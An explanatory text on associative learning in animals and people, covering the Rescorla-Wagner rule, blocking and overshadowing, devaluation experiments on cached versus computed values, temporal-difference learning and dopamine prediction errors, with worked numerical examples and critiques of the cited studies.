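Kamin also found that cues compete when both are new. He trained rats with a light and a faint noise together, and the light later almost stopped their pressing (0.03) while the noise had little effect (0.42). Pavlov had seen this earlier and called it overshadowing. The rule can produce overshadowing if stronger cues have higher learning rates. If the light's learning rate is five times the noise's, the light ends up with five sixths of the total value and the noise with one sixth.

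But with a 4-milliamp shock, both cues suppressed pressing almost completely. Kamin reasoned that a strong shock trains both cues so quickly that neither gets far enough ahead to block the other. Another possibility, consistent with the rule, is that a sixth of a much larger value is still enough to stop a rat from pressing.

### Experiments on overexpectation and protection

Overexpectation is a good test of the rule because common sense suggests the opposite result. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* cites an experiment that Rescorla published in 1970. Animals first trained on two cues separately, and some then received both cues together with the usual single outcome. Those animals later responded less to each cue than animals that skipped the second stage, even though they had more rewarded trials in total.

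The same textbook cites a later finding that the rule does not explain. After overexpectation training, Blaisdell and colleagues presented one of the cues alone without reward, and responding to the other cue recovered. The rule predicts no change in the other cue's value, because that cue was absent. Either a record of its earlier value had survived, or the animals had revised its value when they learned that the presented cue was worth less.

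Kamin's data give some support for protection from extinction. He trained rats to fear a noise and then stopped the shocks. One group heard the noise alone for eight trials, while the other heard it together with a new light. When both groups then heard the noise alone, the rats that had seen the light feared the noise more, with a ratio of 0.17 against 0.33. Kamin concluded that the light had partly protected the noise.

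The light was new, not an established inhibitor, but the rule predicts that it too will partly protect the noise from losing value. On the first unshocked trial the noise is worth 1, the light is worth 0 and the error is −1. Both cues lose the same amount of value, so the light falls below 0 and becomes an inhibitor. With α at 0.1, eight such trials leave the noise at 0.58 and the light at −0.42, whereas eight trials of the noise alone leave it at 0.43.

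But a simpler possible explanation is that the rats treated the noise with the light as a different event that did not bring shock. They had learned to fear the noise on its own, and the final test played it on its own again. Bugelski's old test of the click had the same weakness. Kamin's result is consistent with the rule but is not strong evidence for it, and it does not test the extreme case in which a cue beside a full inhibitor never fades.

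### Extinguishing two cues together

Furlong, Pan and Corbit (2015), in *The effects of compound stimulus extinction and inhibition of noradrenaline reuptake*, tested faster ways to weaken cues that lead people back to drinking. Twelve rats learned to press a lever for alcohol while a light, a noise or a clicker was on. The researchers then presented each cue four times without alcohol, and the rats pressed less for all three.

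In the next session, one sound appeared six times with the light and the other six times alone, still without alcohol. The rats pressed more for the pair than for the single sound, as expected if the values of cues add up. A week later, they pressed less for the sound that had appeared with the light than for the other. Another twelve rats, trained with sugar water instead of alcohol, showed the same pattern.

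Both sounds had the same number of unrewarded presentations, so that number cannot explain the difference. The rule can explain it because the prediction errors differed in size. If every cue was worth 0.3 after the first extinction session, the error was −0.3 for the sound presented alone and −0.6 for the sound presented with the light.

But the rats also pressed the lever more while the light was on, so they made more unrewarded presses with that sound. Those extra presses could have weakened pressing without any larger prediction error for the sound. An experiment in which the cue predicts reward without the animal having to press anything would separate these two explanations.

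### Where the rule fails

The rule cannot change the value of an absent cue, but animals sometimes behave as if they have done so. In backward blocking, the experimenter first rewards cues A and B together and then rewards A alone. Responding to B declines, although B did not appear in the second stage. A person might similarly reason that if A and B together bring one reward, and A turns out to bring it without B, then B probably contributed little.

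*Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* explains both this and latent inhibition with a learner that tracks uncertainty. Suppose the learner starts with a value of 0 and an uncertainty of 1 for each cue, and the noise in the reward is also 1. One reward after A and B together raises each cue's value to 1/3.

That trial also links the two estimates, because it gives the learner evidence about their sum. If A is worth more than it seemed, B is probably worth less. The equations therefore give B a negative learning rate on trials with A alone. In this example, A's rate is 0.4 and B's is −0.2. If a reward of 1 then follows A alone, the error is 2/3, so A's estimate rises to 0.6 and B's falls to 0.2. If no reward follows, the error is −1/3 and B's estimate rises to 0.4.

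Experiments have given conflicting results about how general this is. According to the textbook, Blaisdell and colleagues found that extinguishing the old cue after a blocking experiment restores responding to the blocked cue, as these equations imply. Kamin extinguished the old cue at the same stage and found that blocking persisted, which fits the simpler rule. Animals probably revise the values of absent cues under some conditions, but Kamin's result suggests that they don't always do so.

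The rule also assumes that an animal values a combination of cues by adding up the values of the individual cues. Conditioned reinforcement can test this. In *Elements of a Compound Elicit Little Conditioned Reinforcement*, González, Seitz and colleagues (2021) trained 24 rats with a sound and a flashing light that came on together for ten seconds before a sugar pellet, 32 times a day for four days. The rats then got a lever that produced no food.

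Each lever press turned on both the sound and the light for one group, and only the sound for another. A control group had trained with a different sound, so the sound from its lever had never come before food. The rats that got both the sound and the light pressed much more than the others. Those that got only the familiar sound pressed no more than the control group.

If the light and the sound had shared the value equally, the sound should have been worth about half as much as the pair. González and colleagues suggest that the rats may have learned the pair as a single event, which the sound alone did not resemble closely enough. Alternatively, the light may have overshadowed the sound, which would still fit the rule. Testing the light alone would have helped decide between these explanations. The groups were also small, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the sound.

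González and colleagues describe a related result that Egger and Miller obtained in 1962. A tone came on first, a light joined it, and both ended when food arrived. Only the tone later worked as a reward for pressing a lever. The tone already predicted the food, so the light added no information, much as in blocking. But the two cues also started at different times before the food, and this difference by itself affects how well a cue works as a conditioned reinforcer.

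### Reward credited to the wrong choice

In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, cues share an error because they are present at the same time. An animal that makes a series of choices has a different problem, which is to connect each reward with the choice that produced it. Walton, Behrens and colleagues (2010), in *Separable Learning Systems in the Macaque Brain*, studied what happens when damage to the orbitofrontal cortex disrupts this process. This region lies on the underside of the frontal lobes, above the eyes.

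Six macaques chose repeatedly among three unfamiliar pictures. Each picture brought a reward with some probability. The probabilities changed during the session, and after about 150 choices a different picture became the best one. All the monkeys did the task normally at first. Surgeons then removed orbitofrontal tissue from three, and the other three served as controls.

After surgery, the three monkeys with damage still found the best picture at the start of a session and followed changes in how often it was rewarded. But when another picture became the best, they failed to find it and stay with it. They switched pictures 1.6 to 4.7 times as often as before surgery, depending on the schedule. This frequent switching contradicts a common explanation for such failures, that animals with this damage cannot give up an old choice or do not react when reward stops.

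Walton and colleagues then calculated how far each choice depended on earlier choices and rewards. Before surgery, a monkey's choices depended mainly on which picture had brought which reward. The monkeys also had a weaker tendency to credit a reward to choices made shortly before or after the one that earned it, which the researchers connect with Thorndike's spread of effect. The surgical damage greatly reduced the influence of the correct pairings but did not change this weaker tendency.

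The clearest sign came when a monkey chose picture A several times and then tried picture B. A healthy monkey is less likely to go back to A if choosing B earned a reward. The monkeys with damage were more likely to go back to A after a reward for B than after no reward, and the effect was stronger the longer they had been choosing A.

A learner with a blurred record of its choices would behave like this. Suppose it gives 40 per cent of the credit for each reward to its latest choice and spreads the rest over the choices before it. If it chooses B once after a long run of A and is rewarded, A gets 60 per cent of the credit. During an unbroken run of A, the blur does no harm because A gets all the credit anyway. This explains why the monkeys could follow a good picture once they were choosing it regularly but struggled when they had to sample several. They also had trouble in sessions where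 the odds never changed but rewards were rarer, because they mixed their choices more in those sessions too.

The study compared only three monkeys with three others, and the return to A only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.050). Later work has supported the main idea but moved the critical area. The review *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior* places it towards the outer edge of the orbitofrontal cortex, in area 47/12o, rather than in the more central areas 11 and 13. Disrupting area 47/12o with focused ultrasound, without removing tissue, also makes monkeys credit rewards to the wrong choices. They tend to repeat whatever they chose while rewards were generally frequent, even if that choice earned none of them.

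Brain scans of people suggest the same, although they show only a correlation. In *Reward-Guided Learning with and without Causal Attribution*, some rewards depended on a person's choice and others did not. People whose lateral orbitofrontal cortex responded more strongly to the rewards they had earned were less likely to credit those rewards to a neighbouring choice.

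## Learned values that outlast the reward they came from, from 1972

From the early 1970s, experimenters had a better way than counting presses to tell whether an animal wants a cue for itself or only for the food it predicts. They trained the animal with a cue, changed the food while the cue was absent, and then checked whether the cue still worked.

### Cached and computed values

A cached value is a number stored with a cue, which the learner uses without recalling which reward it came from. The learner works out a computed value when it needs it, by combining its memory of what the cue leads to with how much it wants that outcome now. Researchers call learning model-free if it produces cached values, and model-based if it produces the memory of what leads to what.

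Suppose a light always comes before a sugar pellet worth 1, so the light is also worth 1 under either method. Later the rat eats sugar somewhere else and falls ill, which lowers the pellet's value to 0. When the light next comes on, a rat that computes the light's value gets 0, because it remembers that the light leads to sugar and it no longer wants sugar. A rat with only a cached value still has 1, because the update rule changes an estimate only when its cue is present.

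The cached value starts to fall the first time the light is followed by something worse than predicted. Experimenters therefore leave the food out of the final test, since even one unwanted pellet could begin to correct the value. Leaving the food out also starts extinction, so they need a comparison group that takes the same test but still likes the food.

### Second-order conditioning

In second-order conditioning, an experimenter pairs one cue with reward, then pairs a new cue with the first one without reward. For example, a light comes before food for several days, and then a tone comes before the light, with no food. The learner can update its estimate of the tone's value from its estimate of the light's value, which is an example of bootstrapping.

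If the light starts with a value of 1 and α is 0.1, the first pairing raises the tone's value to 0.1. The light's value drops to 0.9 because no food follows it. After ten pairings the tone peaks at 0.39, and the light has fallen to 0.35. After forty pairings the tone is back down to 0.07. The experimenter has to stop before the tone's value fades, or mix in some trials that pair the light with food.

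The order of training matters too. In sensory preconditioning, the experimenter first presents the tone followed by the light, when neither has any value, and later presents the light followed by food. The table shows the tone's value under each account if the experimenter stops second-order training after ten pairings.

| Training | Later change | Cached value of the tone | Computed value of the tone |
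|---|---|---|---|
| Light with food, then tone with light | Light alone until it is worth 0 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Light with food, then tone with light | Food becomes worthless | 0.39 | 0 |
| Tone with light, then light with food | None | 0 | 1 |
| Tone with light, then light with food | Food becomes worthless | 0 | 0 |

Rizley and Rescorla published a test of the first row in 1972, using shock instead of food. As Rigoli describes such experiments, rats learned that one cue predicted shock and then that a second cue predicted the first. The experimenters then presented the first cue without shock until the rats stopped reacting to it, but the rats still reacted to the second cue.

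Rescorla also tested the second row, with a visual cue, a tone and food. After he devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the visual cue, which had been paired with food, but continued to respond to the tone, which had never been. Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007), in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, cite a 1975 paper by Holland and Rescorla for the same conclusion, that responding to a second-order cue does not depend on the food's current value.

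Both results fit a cached value, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that the animals learned to make a certain movement when they heard the tone without giving the tone any value. A better test would be whether they would press a lever to hear the tone after devaluation, but Rigoli notes that nobody has tried this yet.

Sensory preconditioning gives the opposite result. Rats respond to the preconditioned cue even though the other cue had no learned value when the two were paired. Hart, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex*, found that this responding depends on the current value of the reward. Rats can therefore compute a value through a chain of two cues, so a lack of ability doesn't explain why they fail to do so after second-order conditioning.

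### Pairing the food with illness

Devaluation can also test a cue that came directly before food. Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, gave rats a visual cue followed by sugar water. They then gave the rats the sugar together with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Afterwards, the rats still learned to press a new lever that turned on the cue but delivered no sugar.

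Burke and colleagues repeated the test with flavoured sugar pellets. Each time they presented a 30-second cue, they gave hungry rats three pellets. After two to three weeks of training, they divided the rats into two groups that responded about equally to the cue. One group ate the pellets in their home cages for ten minutes and immediately afterwards got an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. The other group had their injections on the same days but ate the pellets on different days, so they were ill just as often, but not right after eating the pellets. After two or three rounds, the rats that had fallen ill after eating refused the pellets.

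The researchers then took the food tray out of the chamber and put in a lever and a chain. One turned on the trained cue for one second, after every two responses on average. The other did the same for a control cue, which for most rats had never come with food. The rats worked more for the trained cue (p = 0.043), and the researchers found no sign that rats that refused the pellets worked less for it than the others.

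These groups were small, so the statistical result might have been the same even if the cue had lost a third of its value when the food was devalued. The experiment therefore shows only that some of the cue's value survived.

The rats also need to know that the food's value to them has changed. In an experiment by Balleine that Rigoli describes, hungry rats learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenter later let some of them eat their fill. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones when the lever no longer produced food, but stopped after a few trials when it did. They had never eaten this food when full and had to find out that they did not want it. This lack of experience cannot explain Burke's result, because her rats had already refused the pellets.

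### A cue for a flavour

Burke and colleagues also made a cue that predicted a particular flavour but should have had little value of its own. Rats first learned that one visual cue came with pellets of one flavour, such as banana, and another cue with a second flavour, such as grape. The rats liked the two flavours equally but could tell them apart, because after eating their fill of one they preferred the other.

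The researchers then added a new sound to each visual cue and followed both pairs with banana. The sound added to the banana cue gave the rats no new information, so Kamin's blocking should have stopped them from learning about it. The sound added to the grape cue came with food that was as good as predicted but had a different flavour. If only errors in predicted value train cached values, this sound should have gained almost no cached value, although the rats could still learn that it predicted banana.

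All five rats in this experiment went through the whole procedure. On average, they worked about as much for the flavour sound as for a fully trained cue, and less for the blocked sound. A cue can therefore act as a reward because it brings a specific food to mind.

Burke and colleagues report a companion experiment on rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the region whose removal made monkeys credit rewards to the wrong choices. These rats pressed normally for an ordinary trained cue but not for the flavour sound. In undamaged rats, devaluing the food abolished pressing for the flavour sound. This makes the earlier result more convincing, because it shows that devaluation can stop a rat from pressing for a cue. Something about an ordinary cue must therefore protect it from devaluation.

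*Lateral orbitofrontal neurons acquire responses to upshifted, downshifted, or blocked cues* suggests, consistent with these findings, that the orbitofrontal cortex gives access to a memory of the outcome, from which the animal can work out a value when it acts. But the region does not seem necessary for every computed value. In *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex*, Panayi and Killcross (2018) damaged the outer part of the region in rats. Devaluation then no longer had its normal effect on the rats' responses to cues, but it still affected actions they had learned in order to get food.

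Damage to the basolateral amygdala, a cell group deep in the temporal lobe, had a broader effect. Burke's rats with this damage learned to respond to the cue as well as healthy rats did, but they worked no harder for it than for the control cue, whether or not the food had lost its value. An animal can apparently learn that a cue predicts food without coming to treat the cue as a reward. The exact area responsible is less certain, because in many of the rats the damage extended into the neighbouring central nucleus.

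### One cue, several responses

Whether a value seems to survive devaluation depends partly on which response the experimenter measures. When a cue signals food elsewhere in the chamber, some rats approach the cue and others go to where the food will arrive. According to *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (2015), only the approach to the cue persists after the food is devalued.

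Amaya, Stott and Smith (2020), in *Sign-tracking behavior is sensitive to outcome devaluation in a devaluation context-dependent manner*, found that this approach can weaken too, depending on the context of the devaluation. That raises a doubt about Burke's procedure, because her rats learned in their home cages that the pellets made them ill and then took the test in a different chamber, where they may have expected the pellets to be safe. The companion experiment is somewhat reassuring, because devaluation did affect the lever test for the flavour sound.

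Even a single animal can adjust one response to a reward's loss of value but not another. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats kept pressing a lever that had delivered food after illness had put them off that food. But they visited the food tray less often than rats that still liked the food, so they evidently knew it was now bad.

*Dopamine role in learning and action inference* reproduces lever-pressing data from animals that had earned either 120 or 360 rewards before the experimenters devalued the food. Devaluation reduced pressing after the shorter training but had much less effect after the longer training. The usual explanation is that a well-practised action becomes a habit that no longer depends on thinking about the outcome. Rigoli suggests that conditioned reinforcers may follow the same pattern, but no experiment has tested this.

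People show a similar split. Pool, Pauli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural substrates of parallel devaluation-sensitive and devaluation-insensitive Pavlovian learning in humans*, taught 29 people that certain images came before a video of a sweet or salty snack arriving on the left or right of a screen. They ate the snacks between rounds. The researchers then fed them one of the snacks until they found it less pleasant, and showed the images again with the deliveries hidden behind black patches.

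After the devaluation, participants' pupil response to images that predicted the unwanted snack weakened more than their response to the other images. But they still looked to the side where the snack was due. A Bayesian comparison favoured no effect of devaluation on gaze by nearly four to one, although the ordinary test was close to significant (p = 0.071).

The gaze response reflects a memory that a snack will appear on the left, not a cached value. That memory stays correct however little the person wants the snack, so the response can survive devaluation without depending on value. Surviving devaluation is evidence of cached value only if the response depends on value in the first place, as pressing a lever for a cue presumably does.

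Pool and colleagues also scanned the participants' brains. If the brain learns cached values from prediction errors, devaluation should not affect activity in areas that follow those errors until the person has experienced the cue with the unwanted snack. But activity in one such area, covering parts of the ventral striatum and the nearby cingulate cortex, differed between images for the wanted and unwanted snacks. This is fairly weak evidence, with odds of about three to one, against the idea that prediction errors train only cached values. Two other areas that followed prediction errors showed no clear effect.

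Cues may also stop working if their outcome becomes bad enough. Eder and Dignath (2016), in *Cue-elicited food seeking is eliminated with aversive outcomes following outcome devaluation*, found that cues no longer prompted people to seek a food once it had become unpleasant. Cues may still prompt people to seek a food they have merely had enough of.

### Drug cues

Devaluation experiments test whether a value survives a change in the reward, but not how long it survives. Under the update rule, a cached value can last indefinitely if the cue never appears. Someone who spends a month in a clinic, away from the street where they used to buy drugs, never experiences that street without the reward during that time, so its cached value should be the same when they leave. Learning in the clinic that the drug is harmful would lower a computed value but not a cached one. This would help explain why,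 as Burke and colleagues note, relapse after treatment often involves exposure to drug cues.

This explanation isn't specific to drugs, so a cue for sugar should also keep its value over the same month. Comparing drug and sugar cues after equal breaks therefore shows how much the drug itself adds. It could add something in at least two ways. According to Rigoli, animals work harder for conditioned reinforcers when a drug raises dopamine activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, and repeated use also changes the drug's value. A drug user may therefore respond strongly to a cue because its stored value started high or because the drug amplifies that value's effect, not because the value fades unusually slowly.

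### Rigoli's acquired ends

Rigoli uses the devaluation results to argue that animals and people can learn new ends. Most theories instead assume that evolution fixes which outcomes count as ends, such as food when one is hungry. To plan, a decision-maker needs to know what leads to what and how good each outcome is, which the reward function specifies. In Rigoli's example, opening the fridge leads to a chocolate bar, and the reward function gives the chocolate 10 and the fridge 0, so the fridge is only a means.

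According to Rigoli, conditioning can add to what an animal finds rewarding. Pairing a cue with food gives the cue a cached value, and the animal later treats that value as part of the reward function when it plans what to do. His main evidence is an experiment by Parkinson in which rats worked for a cue even when the sugar it predicted was worthless to them, so he concludes that they must have wanted the cue as an end. He accepts that a cue can also be a means, since responses to a cue that came directly before food often weaken when the food loses its value.

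Rigoli also suggests why evolution might favour this. In chess, nobody can calculate every line of play to the end, so players aim for intermediate goals such as winning a piece. Similarly, an animal that values the usual signs of food for their own sake doesn't have to plan all the way to the meal.

One objection is that a reward function, by definition, contains no cached values. Rigoli replies that this definition is too strict, because anyone who accepts that a reward function can be learned must also accept cached values in it. That may settle the definition, but it does not show that rats plan this way. The cue could have strengthened lever pressing directly, as a pellet might, without the rat ever planning to obtain the cue.

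Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, describe another possible source of new goals. Children aged three to five did no better at a task when correct answers earned them plastic discs. After they had seen other children receive discs, the discs improved their performance. Rigoli and Lennon conclude that the children had adopted the other children's goal. But the children may have thought the discs were useful for something, and the experiment did not include a test equivalent to devaluation that could rule this out.

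### Or an out-of-date estimate

A sceptic can accept all the rat results and still deny that the rats value the cue for its own sake. A cached value is an estimate of future reward. The experimenter changed the reward while the cue was absent, so the estimate is now wrong, and the rat has had no chance to correct it. On this view, a rat that works for the cue is like someone who walks to a shop because they don't know it closed yesterday, not because they value the shop itself.

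Second-order conditioning cannot be used to distinguish between these views, because a tone can gain value from the estimated value of the light whether that estimate is right or wrong, and whether or not the light is valued for its own sake.

Long extinction would be more informative. Let w be the value of the cue as an end in itself, so that the update rule becomes

V becomes V + α(R + w − V).

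If the cue keeps appearing without food, R is 0 and V settles at w, which is 0 for an out-of-date estimate. With V starting at 1 and α at 0.1, the value after ten presentations is 0.35 if w is 0 and 0.54 if w is 0.3. After forty presentations, it is 0.01 if w is 0 and 0.31 if w is 0.3. A short test could easily miss the difference, but in a long one the rats should stop preferring the cue to a control cue if w is 0 and settle at a lasting preference if w is 0.3.

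The evidence favours the sceptic, since conditioned reinforcers generally lose their effect when reward stops. In Burke's experiment, healthy rats' preference for the trained cue grew over three daily sessions without food. But the rats were still learning what the lever and the chain did, so the result is weak evidence of where their preference would have settled.

Rigoli acknowledges that acquired ends can be extinguished, but he doubts that extinction always erases their value. Extinguished responses to cues can return when the animal is in a different place (renewal), and the value of conditioned reinforcers may return in the same way, though he regards this as an open question. Even if it does, the returning value could be an old estimate that the animal never had reason to correct in that place. He also points out that people mostly acquire their ethical values when young and largely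 keep them. Those values could instead last because family and friends keep rewarding them with approval.

If acquired ends can fade in the same way as estimates, the main remaining difference is whether the animal uses the cue as a goal when it plans. An experimenter could test this by training rats to press one lever for a light and another for a tone, with both cues equally valuable, and then pairing the light with shock while the levers are absent. The levers would then be returned, but pressing them would produce nothing. Rats that plan to obtain the light should press its lever less from the first minute. If the light had only strengthened the rats' pressing, they should press both levers equally, because they would not have experienced the lever together with the light's new value.

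## Temporal-difference learning and dopamine, 1981 to 1997

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats a trial as a single moment with some cues and one outcome, so it cannot explain second-order conditioning, in which a tone gains value by coming before a light that was already paired with food. The tone's value starts at 0, and nothing in the rule can raise it because no food arrives on the trials with the tone.

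From 1981 the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed what is now called temporal-difference (TD) learning, a way to correct predictions from one moment to the next. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) credit them with bringing the method into psychology and biology, and note that data on animal learning inspired it. By 1992 computer scientists had used it to teach a computer backgammon, according to The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward*.

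### An error at every step

The TD error, written δ (delta), is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now).

V(now) is the value estimate for the learner's present situation, V(next) is the estimate for the situation that follows, and r is any reward that arrives in between. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 by which the learner multiplies value for each step of delay. The learner then changes its estimate in the usual way:

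V(now) becomes V(now) + αδ.

When the discount factor γ is 1, a distant reward counts as much as a near one. When γ is 0.9, delaying a reward of 1 by ten steps reduces its value to 0.35. When γ is 0, only immediate reward counts, and *Learning to predict*, a chapter of *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, shows that temporal-difference learning then becomes the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

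Value here means the discounted sum of all future rewards. If the estimates are right, the value of the current situation must equal, on average, the next reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. The formula relies on this equality, which the learner can check after one step instead of waiting for every reward in the trial and remembering which estimates to correct.

Suppose the noughts-and-crosses program gives a position a value of 0.5. Its opponent then blunders, and the program reaches a position that it values at 0.8. With γ at 1 and α at 0.1, the error is 0.3, so the earlier position's value rises to 0.53 before anyone has won. Correcting one estimate with another in this way is called bootstrapping. If the 0.8 is wrong, part of the mistake carries over into the 0.53. More experience normally corrects such mistakes when each situation has its own entry in a table, but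 they can grow without limit when situations share weights.

### A chain of two cues

In the table below, cue A always leads to cue B, and B leads to food worth 1. The learning rate is 0.5 and γ is 1. The two right-hand columns start after full learning, when the experimenter stops giving food but still presents A and then B.

| Trial | Learning: A | Learning: B | Food stopped: A | Food stopped: B |
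|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

On the first trial, A leads to B, which has no value yet, so the error for A is 0. Food then follows B, which gives an error of 1 and raises B's value to 0.5. On the second trial, B is worth 0.5 when it follows A, so the error for A is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and A's value rises to 0.25. Value moves back one cue per trial, so in a chain of ten cues the first gains no value until the tenth trial.

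The loss of value moves back from B to A in the same way. On the first trial without food, B loses half its value, but A keeps all of its value because it still leads to a cue worth 1. A starts to fall only on the second trial, and after five trials it is worth six times as much as B. An experimenter who tested only A after one unrewarded trial would wrongly conclude that withholding the food had no effect.

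This delay depends on B still following A. If the experimenter presented A alone, A's value would fall to 0.5 on the first trial. The delay also applies only to cached values, since a computed value for A could fall after a single missed meal.

### Why a click can train a new response

The TD formula also explains conditioned reinforcement without any extra mechanism. Suppose a rat has learned that a click is worth 1, then presses a lever for the first time and hears the click. No food arrives, so r is 0. But the rat has moved from a situation worth 0 to one worth 1, so the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. An unexpected pellet would produce the same error, so a rise in predicted reward can strengthen the press just as food can.

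In Skinner's test, however, the click loses value each time the rat hears it. With α at 0.1 and γ at 1, its value after n clicks is 0.9ⁿ. Each press moves the value of pressing a tenth of the way towards the click's current value, which gives

value of pressing = 0.1n × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹.

| Presses so far | Value of the click | Value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
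| 9 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The value of pressing peaks near 0.39 at the ninth and tenth presses and then declines. The calculation is the same as for the tone in second-order conditioning, with a press in place of the tone. After the tenth press, the click has a lower value than pressing, so each further click lowers the value of pressing.

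Slower learning does not raise the peak value of pressing. With α at 0.01, the peak comes at about the hundredth press and is 0.37. The peak is higher if the agent learns about the lever faster than the click loses its value. With a learning rate of 0.3 for the press and 0.1 for the click, the value of pressing peaks at 0.63 on the fifth press.

The calculation fits the pattern of Skinner's results fairly well. For rats trained with food, the value of pressing is at its full level when extinction begins. For rats working for the click alone, it starts at 0 and never rises above 0.39, which would explain why their early pressing was slower. The calculation does not predict how many times a rat will press, because that also depends on how the rat turns value into action.

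If the experimenter keeps pairing the click with food between presses, so that the click's value stays at 1, the value of pressing reaches 0.65 after ten presses and 0.99 after forty, and it does not decline. The chimpanzees' tokens probably kept their power for the same reason.

Second-order training that goes on too long can remove the effect and even lead to inhibition. *Learning to predict* cites a 1994 experiment by Yin and colleagues in which more pairings of a new cue with an already trained one shifted the result from second-order conditioning towards inhibition. The new cue had come to signal that food would not follow the old one. A TD learner may end with a value of 0 or a negative value for such a cue, depending on how it represents the two cues, for example on whether they share features.

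### The monkey recordings

In the 1980s and early 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his co-workers recorded from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. Montague et al. (1996) compared these recordings with a TD model, and Schultz, Dayan and Montague published the best-known account of the comparison in 1997.

In one task, a small light came on and a monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light. The neurons now fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its usual rate at the moment the juice would have come.

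These responses match the TD error closely. In the table, the juice is worth 1 and γ is 1.

| Event | r | V(next) | V(now) | δ | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected juice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Burst |
| Light comes on, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Burst |
| Expected juice arrives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No clear response |
| Expected juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Dip |

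The burst moves back no earlier than the light because the monkey cannot tell when the light will come on. If a sound always came before the light, the burst should move back to the sound. Schultz and colleagues similarly predicted that if two lights came before the juice, the neurons would respond only to the first. If the second light failed to appear, their firing should dip at the time it was due.

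The dip in dopamine firing when the juice didn't come occurred more than a second after the light, with no other signal in between, so the brain must have kept track of the time. The model does this with a separate weight for each moment after the light comes on. Schultz and colleagues chose this method for simplicity and acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain represents such intervals.

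The simplest temporal-difference model does not fully explain what happens when the timing of the juice changes. Dopamine neurons fired a burst when juice came half a second early or late, but their firing dipped at the usual time only when the juice was late. If the model's weights for later moments still predict juice after an early delivery, there should be a dip then too. The monkeys apparently stopped expecting the juice once they had it, so a model needs some way to cancel the prediction after early delivery.

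If each moment has its own weight, the error should also move gradually from the reward towards the cue, as value moved along the chain from B to A. The early monkey work compared responses before and after learning, so how they changed during learning remained uncertain. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that a study by Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues found such a gradual shift in dopamine responses.

Schultz and colleagues suggested that the brain could use the same prediction error to choose actions. In a maze, a rat may not reach a dead end until many steps after a wrong turn. But if it has learned a value for each place, a bad turn produces a negative error at once. One simple strategy is to continue with an action while the error is positive and otherwise try another at random. A model that did this could reproduce how bees forage among flowers with variable amounts of nectar.

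A temporal-difference error is a single number. The dopamine neurons responded similarly to apple and to juice, so their firing did not show which reward had arrived. An animal that relied on this signal alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty.

Later recordings supported the TD account under more demanding conditions. *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* lists tests with blocking and with inhibitors, where learning based on the number of pairings would predict different results from learning based on prediction error. Other studies have found dopamine responses to movement, threats and novelty, and researchers still disagree about how much of this the TD account can explain.

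### Adding and removing dopamine

Recordings alone cannot show that dopamine changes learned values, but by 1997 there was also some causal evidence. Rats pressed a bar to electrically stimulate certain brain sites, often choosing this over food or sex, and drugs that blocked dopamine receptors slowed their learning to press a bar for food. Neither method isolated the effect of brief dopamine bursts, because an electrode excites every kind of cell around it and a drug acts for much longer than a burst of firing.

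Optogenetics later let experimenters make chosen neurons sensitive to light and switch them on or off at a particular moment. This allows a direct test with blocking. If an experimenter adds a burst of dopamine when the food arrives, the rat should learn about the new cue even though the old one already predicts the food. Starkweather and Uchida (2021), in *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors*, conclude that several optogenetic studies support the view that brief dopamine signals act as TD errors.

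Maes and colleagues used blocking to test whether the dopamine burst at a learned cue represents the cue's value or a prediction error. If it represents value, suppressing it should remove the prediction of food, so the food would be surprising and the animal should learn about the new cue. If it is an error, suppressing it should leave the stored prediction intact, and the learned cue should still block learning about the new one. Their results supported the error interpretation.

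### Redish's model of addiction

A TD learner stops changing its estimates once its predictions are right, because the error is then 0. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, whatever the user predicted. Redish proposed in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004) that this extra dopamine acts as a positive prediction error that learning can never cancel.

Let D be the error that the drug adds. In Redish's model, δ is whichever of these is larger:

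r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, or D.

In one of his simulations, the drug had an ordinary reward of 1 and a D of 0.025. With α at 0.1, γ at 1 and nothing of value after the drug, the value of taking it reaches 1 after about 36 doses, much as the value of food would. Food's value would level off there, but the drug's value keeps rising by 0.0025 with each dose and reaches 2 after another 400 doses.

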